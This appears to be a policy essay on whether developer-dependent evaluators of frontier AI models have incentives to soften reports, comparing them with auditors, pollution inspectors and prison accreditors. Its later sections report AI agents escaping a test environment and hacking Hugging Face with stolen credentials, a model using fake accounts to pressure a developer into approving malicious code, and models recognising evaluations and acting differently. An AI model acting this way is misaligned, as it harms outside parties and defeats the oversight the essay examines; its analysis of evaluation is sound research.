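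The pressure continues. In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed an authorised colleague to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, even though the colleague had decided it didn't meet the standards. That month the FAA also let Boeing resume the final safety sign-off of some new aircraft, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA had taken this power away for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In mid-2025 it also renewed, for three years, Boeing's wider authority to certify its own work.

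### Company audits under public inspection

Companies that sell shares to the public also choose and pay the accountants who audit them. This arrangement failed at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, and a critical audit would have put both fees at risk.

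Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now has to choose the auditor, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which licenses audit firms, inspects a sample of their audits and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't threaten the board's income. Congress didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had recommended it, as Duflo and colleagues note.

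Some governments refused for years to let the board inspect audit firms in their countries, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, so who paid can't explain the difference. But the countries that allowed inspections may have differed from the rest in other ways.

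Audit firms behave as if these inspections matter. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest, agreed to pay $50 million because its staff had used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and had cheated on training exams. Former employees of the board who had joined KPMG helped get the lists. The scandal shows that the firm feared a back-check, but also that people who carry out back-checks may want jobs with the firms they check.

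Investors can also sue an auditor that approves false accounts, and the auditor can lose far more than one client's fee. Arthur Andersen collapsed within months of its indictment for destroying Enron documents, although the Supreme Court later overturned its conviction.

Company audits are evidence that client payment can be tolerable, but they don't show that it is harmless, because the system still fails fairly often. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed. That figure overstates the failure rate for audits in general, because the board deliberately picks many risky audits and thin evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. In Germany, the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. EY, another of the four largest firms,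 had approved its accounts for years.

### When does client payment do most harm?

Having clients pay their auditors did the most harm in Gujarat, where a plant could easily find another auditor and nobody routinely repeated the measurements. Auditors there could lose their licences, as American accountants can, but the regulator seldom had the evidence to revoke one. The threat of losing a licence or facing legal action probably does little to deter misconduct unless someone regularly checks the inspector's work.

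A reputation can replace such checks only if mistakes come to light soon enough. An overrated bond may not default for years, if ever, and by then the agency has collected its fees. A handful of agencies dominated credit ratings and were still lenient, so having only a few large inspectors doesn't guarantee honesty. The agencies were more lenient when the client had more to lose, so back-checks should concentrate on cases where a bad report would cost the client the most.

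Having the client pay the inspector did the least harm where the client needed people to believe the report. The cleaner plants in Gujarat seem to have paid more for accurate auditors, and a sound company gains from an audit that investors trust. But a dirty plant or a failing company benefits from a report that hides its problems, and an honest report matters most in those cases.

It also helps if the inspector can afford to lose a client. A large accounting firm has many clients, so it depends less on any one of them than a Boeing engineer depends on Boeing. The American Correctional Association also has many clients, but accreditation fees made up almost half its income, and no public body regularly repeats its audits. In those respects, prison accreditation is more like Gujarat's old pollution audits than like American company audits.

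## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and on what terms?

The American Correctional Association gets much of its income from the prisons it accredits. Some of the best-known AI evaluators take no fees from developers, so they look more independent if judged on payment alone. But they can't test an unreleased model or read a company's safety records without the company's cooperation, and donors can't provide that access.

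### Who pays the evaluators?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced models. It relies mainly on donations. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were below senior level and their donations made up less than half its funding.

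METR does accept "significant free tokens", or free use of the companies' models, which developers usually charge for by the token (a small piece of text). It uses this access for its general research as well as for evaluations, and Barnes listed it among METR's conflicting incentives.

People with a stake in a developer can also fund an evaluator indirectly. METR received some donations on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tests model ability, lists five grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling $34.6 million. That foundation's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested early in Anthropic. These links are much weaker than a fee, because Anthropic can't cancel a foundation's grant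 after a harsh report.

Companies also do this work. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, and it has a monitoring product called Watcher. Apollo and Transluce, a nonprofit, are both currently assessing models at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Transluce takes no payment for this, but it is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo.

Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, is closer to a supplier than an inspector. Its findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An inspector that could sell itself to the company it inspects has a reason to please that company, even if it charges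 nothing.

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both generally test models under voluntary agreements, so they too rely on developers for access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys developers on safety, that both government bodies, METR, Apollo and the company Pattern Labs had helped check its models for key risks. OpenAI gave the outside testers of its o3 model early versions as well as the final release candidates.

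Public and private evaluators are financially linked. The British institute helps fund METR, and METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces EU rules on these same developers. Governments also have an interest in AI succeeding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which includes Britain, the United States and the EU, describes outside evaluators as crucial to "trusted adoption" of AI. That is a much weaker pressure than ICE's need for detention beds, but a publicly funded evaluator can still have a stake in the result.

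### What 75 system cards show

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders.

Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

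The funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. A few names would come up several times even if each evaluator drew its funders at random from a list, but the researchers found that the actual funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Ten evaluators may therefore be less independent of one another than they appear, since one foundation's change of priorities could hurt several of them at once.

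The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It would omit any undisclosed fees, so developers may fund more of the outside work than the study found. It would also omit any evaluation that a developer left out of its system card, which is most likely when the result is embarrassing. Free model access may also be missing, since it isn't a grant.

The number of evaluations is a poor measure of their depth, because an automated test that takes an afternoon and an investigation that takes three months each count once. The study also didn't re-run any tests, whereas the researchers in Gujarat did so with their back-checks. It can show which evaluators have a financial tie to a developer, but not whether the tie changed a result.

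### What developers say outside testing is for

The largest developers set out their view of good practice through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025). In its account, a developer's internal team first assesses what a model can do, then whether the safeguards are good enough. The forum recommends that outsiders complement either stage "where appropriate", by confirming the developer's claims, bringing independent methods or adding expertise the company lacks.

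That qualification leaves the decision with the developer. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, commits it to outside evaluation of a model's dangerous abilities only if OpenAI decides that a release needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for its commitment to having outsiders replicate its evaluations. CoreCivic, by contrast, doesn't get to decide whether Tennessee's monitors visit the prisons it runs.

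OpenAI has often gone further than its framework requires. In its description of external testing, OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4, and that the outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, long autonomous tasks, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory experiments. But this extra testing is voluntary, and OpenAI could omit it for its next model.

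Until recently, most outside testers also had to wait for the final version of the model, which they received shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests this late miss weak monitoring and any harm the model has already done inside the company, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

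Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that nuclear regulators have long done something similar. Most AI evaluators, however, have never had access to a developer's live internal systems.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then made the same pledge.

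Anthropic started the following month. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR would have this access and publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but can't veto their conclusions.

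Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. These evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. The partnership is small relative to Accenture's total revenue, so it hardly makes Accenture financially dependent on Anthropic, but it does give Accenture a reason to want Claude to be well regarded.

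In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

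That may well be true, and METR told readers what kind of evidence was missing, so this isn't a softened report in the usual sense. But outsiders can't check whether the conclusions follow from evidence they haven't seen. A right to redact only non-public information is also broader than it sounds, because evaluators go inside a company to find non-public information.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

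OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.

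The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, some internal tests and safety documents |
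| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto over conclusions | Information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the terms of evaluation. OpenAI provides the computing, devices and workspace, and can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask to see more than the agreement covers, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the wording of its report, although OpenAI reads it before publication. OpenAI's announcement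 also provides for delays before assessors publish.

Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This is a useful safeguard because people outside the company's management will see evidence that the public can't. But the committee members belong to the same organisation and can keep what they learn private.

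The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction, because it covers the period before release that most worries Apollo. Transluce will be able to test at least one such model and read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If Transluce found a dangerous flaw in that model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

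Apollo can't publish a claim on an OpenAI employee's word alone. If an employee told its team that monitoring had failed for a week, Apollo would need formal confirmation from OpenAI or evidence of its own before publishing this. There is a reasonable case for the rule, since an employee can be mistaken, but it gives OpenAI a say over a kind of evidence that prison inspectors obtain through private interviews. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

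NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, but he welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. The limits are also easier to judge than they used to be. In January, Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually granted access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw.

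OpenAI's pilots also end on their own, so if OpenAI dislikes a report, it can decline to arrange another assessment rather than expel the evaluator. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce will be judging OpenAI while negotiating with it for broader access.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR has no such end date, but Anthropic entered it voluntarily. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke at will any authority METR has over it. Anthropic made its promise in public and would be embarrassed to send METR away, which gives METR some protection but no right to stay. An English prison company, by contrast, can't remove the government's controller.

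### What the AEF-1 standard adds

Evaluators have begun to set their own minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard for the access, independence and transparency an outside evaluation should have. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

Disclosing these conditions matters because the same result can mean different things under different conditions. Suppose an evaluator reads 500 records of a model's behaviour and finds no deception. This is fairly good evidence if the evaluator drew the records at random from everything the model did that month, but poor evidence if the developer picked them. Readers also need to know who paid, who chose the evaluator's staff and whether the developer could change the report. Transluce published its answers to most of these questions before it started, so readers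 can check its final report against them.

AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can turn down an evaluator that insists on better terms and look for one that asks for less, much as a bond issuer can shop for a rating. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues call for stronger rules, including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit.

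### Access as a form of payment

METR has been unusually frank about how its dependence on access affects its work. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information, and none of them paid METR.

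METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced the project. METR let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the release of its non-public information. Four companies finished, but under those terms readers couldn't have known if a fifth had dropped out. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

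Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is often good editing, but an equally weak claim that was flattering might have stayed in. METR stands by its conclusions, and its terms were better than before. Some earlier arrangements had required it to submit reports for approval, but this time the companies had no right to approve the public report.

Dependence on access can influence even an evaluator that cares only about safety. Suppose METR has a minor criticism of a company and thinks publishing it carries a 10% chance of losing that company's cooperation next year. If METR believes its next report could help prevent a disaster, it may honestly decide the criticism isn't worth the risk. This reasoning is more dangerous when the criticism is serious, because the company is then more likely to withdraw. Losing access could eventually cost METR money too, since donors presumably support it partly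 because it can see what others can't.

Evaluators also restrict themselves to earn a developer's trust. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The precaution is sensible, but it means fewer colleagues could notice if someone had been too lenient. Social ties may add to the pressure to be lenient. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside.

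METR and AI developers depend on each other, though probably not equally. A developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims needs an evaluator with a good reputation, and there are few of those. METR also works with several developers, so it could continue without any one of them. This gives it some bargaining power, as the improved terms of its 2026 report suggest. But METR needs a developer's cooperation to study an unreleased model, and the developer can train and sell that model without METR.

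Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, offers a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own judgement. Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. She accepts that redactions will limit what evaluators can publish, and Anthropic's redactions did so six weeks later.

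## Do evaluators paid by developers have the same reason to under-report failures?

An evaluator paid by a developer has the same kind of reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors had when factories hired them, because publishing a harsh report could lose it income. It could also lose access, which METR depends on developers for even though it takes no fee from them. The strength of the incentive depends on how readily developers drop critical evaluators and how often anyone discovers a softened report, and there is little evidence on either.

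### The argument in premises

The argument that paid AI evaluators will soften their reports runs as follows:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator.
2. A damaging report makes the developer less likely to hire that evaluator again.
3. Outsiders seldom discover that an evaluator has softened a report.
4. So an evaluator does better by softening its reports.

Developers choose their evaluators today, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and new laws might not change this. Several American proposals would have the government license or approve private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to certify developers. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically still select and pay these bodies.

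METR and Transluce, two of the best-known evaluators, don't charge developers, so the argument doesn't fit them exactly. Paid work is more common among auditors of other automated systems. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade auditors' independence on four levels. The lowest is a company that reviews itself, and the highest is an outside auditor with enforceable rights of access, appointed and paid by someone other than the company. The second-highest is a separate organisation paid by the party it audits, which they say describes most third-party audits of algorithms. METR falls somewhere between the top two levels, because developers don't pay it but do decide whether to give it access.

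It is less clear that an evaluator loses its place if it criticizes a developer. In May 2026, METR published a review of a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Three months later, METR's staff were working inside Anthropic with much deeper access than before.

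However, METR's criticism was fairly easy to accept because METR agreed with the conclusion based on later evidence, including its own tests. A report that a new model was too dangerous to release would harm Anthropic far more, and this episode can't show how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that wrote one.

The chance of discovering a softened report depends heavily on which drafts the public can see. In May, METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and added an appendix on the differences, so readers could check whether METR had softened its review without good reason. They can't do this with METR's September summary of its tests on another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to METR (2026), it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version.

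Anthropic had even more control over a METR review published in October, because it could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review of the text. That is reassuring about their review, but the public might never have learned of it if Anthropic had used its veto. Published reviews without redactions therefore can't show how often developers block others.

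### When softening pays

Suppose for now that an evaluator cares only about money. Let *q* be the added chance that a frank report loses the client, and *V* the value of that client. Let *p* be the chance that somebody exposes a softened report, and *L* the evaluator's loss if that happens. Softening pays when:

q × V > p × L

Suppose, for illustration, that a client is worth $10 million to an evaluator and that a frank report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing it. Softening the report then saves the evaluator an expected $3 million. If exposure for softening it would cost $40 million and has a 5% chance of happening, the expected cost is $2 million, so the evaluator comes out ahead by softening. Frankness becomes the better financial choice once the chance of exposure exceeds 7.5%. At 10%, for example, the expected cost of softening is $4 million.

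The number of clients also matters because it limits what an evaluator can lose. If exposure would cost an evaluator all its clients, each worth the same amount, the $40 million loss represents four clients. If the two probabilities stay at 30% and 5%, softening is profitable for any evaluator with fewer than six clients (0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6).

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which it has tried out risk assessments. A commercial evaluator that charged those five companies would gain slightly from softening its findings at these odds. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients would have much more to lose by doing the same.

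The chance of exposure also depends on how an evaluator softens its report. Someone may catch a false number, but an evaluator runs very little risk if it leads with whichever of several defensible numbers is most favorable to the developer.

### METR's findings about Anthropic

METR had that kind of choice in November 2026, when it published two documents about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. One reviewed Anthropic's public report from August, which said that AI was speeding up the company's work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded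 a factor of two.

Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was literally true but gave a milder impression than its private report, much as a softened inspection report would. METR could point this out only because it had seen both versions.

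METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

For the other document, METR measured the acceleration itself. On one of its main measures, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR judged the overall figure to be about two, but said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

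An evaluator that wanted to play down the acceleration could have led with 1.1 or 1.4 without saying anything false. METR led with a figure of two, which suggests that it didn't soften its main conclusion. But Anthropic may not have minded that figure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down, and rapid acceleration supported his argument. METR's criticism of the August report was probably less welcome, because it concerned Anthropic's candour.

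METR's staff also seem free to say what they think. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her statement is stronger than METR's wording, but she was writing in November and METR was describing July, so the difference doesn't suggest that METR had softened its review.

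The redactions make it hard to judge METR's work further. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence does, but readers can't check whether it does.

The episode is a limited test of the argument about paid evaluators because METR wasn't paid. It shows that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticise it in public. An evaluator that relied on the developer's fees to pay its staff might have behaved differently.

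### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who explain its systems and can point out problems. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how safely employees can do this.

The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

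OpenAI says an investigation found that the three fired safety researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the information was, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the case concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

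The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He got no further details, and says that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three allege in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also answered their letter with an internal memo.

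The two accounts of the contact with METR are partly compatible, because OpenAI could have asked Korbak to talk to METR and still objected to something he passed on. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what he sent and what rules he had been given. OpenAI continued to work with METR afterwards, agreeing in November to let it look for misbehaviour during a large training run.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make inspections less thorough. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work as they used to. An employee who isn't sure what is allowed may answer an evaluator's questions narrowly and volunteer nothing. The evaluator could then write an honest report that misses a fault several employees knew about. Similarly, ICE's contract officials hesitated to report breaches because they feared their managers.

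Neither this dispute nor METR's reviews provide a documented case of a paid AI evaluator softening a report for a developer. That is only weak evidence that evaluators are honest, because few people could notice if they weren't. In Gujarat, researchers could measure the false reporting only after sending someone to repeat the auditors' readings.

### Short tests and narrow questions

An evaluator can miss faults without wanting to please the developer. The Nakamoto Group's inspectors, for instance, had far too little time at ICE's detention centres, and tests of new AI models can also be short.

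In June 2026 METR (2026) ran another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find out quickly the most the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. Because it did so well on the hardest tasks available, METR could set a lower limit on its ability but not an upper one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

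METR had ten business days of access for its September assessment of Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of one of Anthropic's teams. METR also ran a few tests of its own. The assessment covered only the model's ability to do AI research, so a reassuring result would be no evidence about whether the model might, for example, help someone make a weapon.

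METR was open about these limits, whereas Nakamoto's inspectors recorded some checks they had not done properly. Someone who reads METR's summary can judge how much the test shows, but a customer who hears only that METR tested the model before release may assume the test was much more thorough.

The November assessment was more thorough. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is still a small effort for assessing a company with thousands of employees. METR has about 35, and Gyges argues that even a fully independent METR couldn't keep a proper record of what Anthropic does.

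Evaluators can stretch a small staff by using AI to help with the analysis, but this creates another way to miss faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it audits may share that system's blind spots. Suppose the developer's own system and the AI auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults escape both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is:

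0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

So 12% of faults escape, three times as many. Adding more auditors built on the same model helps much less than adding one built on a different model. METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis in its November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. That doesn't show that METR missed anything, but such an analysis would be worth repeating with another company's model.

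### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

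A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own figures, which come closer to measuring whether it does. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour in automated audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

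As cheema complains, Anthropic said little or nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 1% of tests, the rate in ordinary use could be 1% or several times that, and the 43% figure doesn't show which.

The same doubt affects comparisons between models. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

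A model that behaves well because it detects a test is somewhat like a detention centre that repaints its walls before an announced inspection, since good results may overstate everyday conduct in both cases. A prison inspector can turn up without notice, but an AI evaluator can't do this as easily because the model may detect the test from the task itself, for example from an implausible company name or an unusually tempting opportunity to cheat. The evaluator has to build more realistic tests or study how the model behaves when customers use it.

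The comparison also fails because a model may behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, whereas a prison manager who expects inspectors has no comparable reason to treat prisoners worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly.

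Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. This advice is also useful against softened reports, because a lenient evaluator could otherwise leave out a bad result on the convenient grounds that the model knew it was being tested, without saying anything false.

Taxpayers fund AISI, and it still has to deal with models that recognise its tests, so changing who pays the evaluator wouldn't solve that problem. But who pays could affect how hard the evaluator tries to solve it. More realistic tests cost money, and a developer has little reason to pay for them if its model looks good on the existing ones.

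### What strengthens or weakens the incentive

The small number of developers probably strengthens the incentive to soften reports. An evaluator that loses one of five equal-paying clients loses a fifth of its income and can't easily find a replacement. Developers may also notice how an evaluator treats their rivals. If a harsh report about one company made two others less willing to hire the evaluator, it would have to include part of those two companies' fees in *V*.

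Many evaluators want to do more than make money. METR says that it exists to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. If its staff would hate to publish a misleading report, they bear an additional cost, *M*, and softening pays only when:

q × V > p × L + M

In the first example, any *M* above $1 million would make honesty the better choice. But a sense of mission can fade as an organisation grows, and commercial evaluators that enter the market later may never have had one. The American Correctional Association also has a professional mission, yet it hardly ever refuses to accredit a prison.

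Anyone can buy access to a released model and try to get past its safeguards, whereas a journalist can't walk into a prison and count the guards. This makes it riskier for evaluators to understate a model's failures. For example, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, so a report that described it as well behaved would have been easy to challenge.

Retesting won't always expose a lenient evaluator, though. A developer may have changed the model since the original test, so a different result doesn't prove leniency. Outsiders also can't retest a model that a company uses only internally, or see evidence the company has redacted, so an evaluator could soften its findings about either with much less fear of exposure.

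An evaluator's incentive to report a fault also depends on how soon the fault would cause harm. A fault that leads to a break-in within weeks, like the one at Hugging Face, would quickly embarrass an evaluator that had called the agents safe. Other faults, such as a model subtly distorting its developer's safety research, could take years to show, and the evaluators who had approved the model might have changed jobs by then.

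The worst harms might come without any smaller failures first to show that an evaluator was unreliable. The evaluator would also lose far less than everyone else. Suppose an evaluator worth $40 million softens a report about a fault that has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The evaluator can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $2 million, while the expected damage to others is $500 million.

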